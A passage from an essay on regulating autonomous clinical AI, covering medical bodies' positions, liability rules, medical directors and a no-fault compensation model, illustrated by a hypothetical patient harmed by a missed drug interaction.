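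The American College of Physicians takes a firmer position. In its 2024 policy paper, it states that AI should "complement, not supplant" clinicians' reasoning and decisions and "should not replace physician decision-making", as quoted in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, also prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Its statement on the subject, first adopted in 2019, presents AI as working alongside human decision-making.

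The first principle of the WHO's 2021 guidance is to protect human autonomy, meaning that people should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. But the guidance also describes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system and people supervise it at chosen points before and after it acts. That could allow a machine to decide routine cases by itself, as long as people actually supervised it.

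Doctors gain from some of these positions, since a rule that only physicians may decide protects their work and income. That gain doesn't make a rule wrong. A ban on calling AI a doctor, for instance, keeps patients from misunderstanding what is treating them and has no downside for them. But requiring a doctor to approve every renewal protects patients only where the approval prevents more harm than the delay causes.

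A rule that makes a hurried doctor liable for whatever she signs protects neither doctors nor patients. Under AMA policy from 2019, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. This protects doctors from paying for mistakes they could not prevent, and gives patients a defendant with more money.

### Payment and explanation

If the hospital pays Daniel $200,000, he can cover his bills, but he may still want to know why nobody noticed the interaction and whether it could happen again. Under strict liability, he doesn't have to prove fault, so the hospital can more easily settle without finding out who approved the update or whether anyone tested it.

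The ALEC draft would require each company with an autonomous service to appoint a medical director to oversee the service's safety and quality of care. But the appointment would not by itself make her professionally liable for what the AI does. It is fair to protect her from paying for every error, since the company has the money and she may have done her job well. She should still have to explain an error to the patient, and regulators should be able to discipline her if she ignored warnings.

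New Zealand separates payment from accountability in ordinary medicine. A public scheme compensates patients for treatment injuries without requiring proof of fault, while an independent Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints about care. A similar arrangement for AI could pay Daniel promptly and require a named person who has the power to stop the service to tell him what went wrong and what has changed. If that person can't find out why the AI missed the interaction, the hospital still owes Daniel the money, but it should stop the AI from prescribing until someone can show that the fault is gone.
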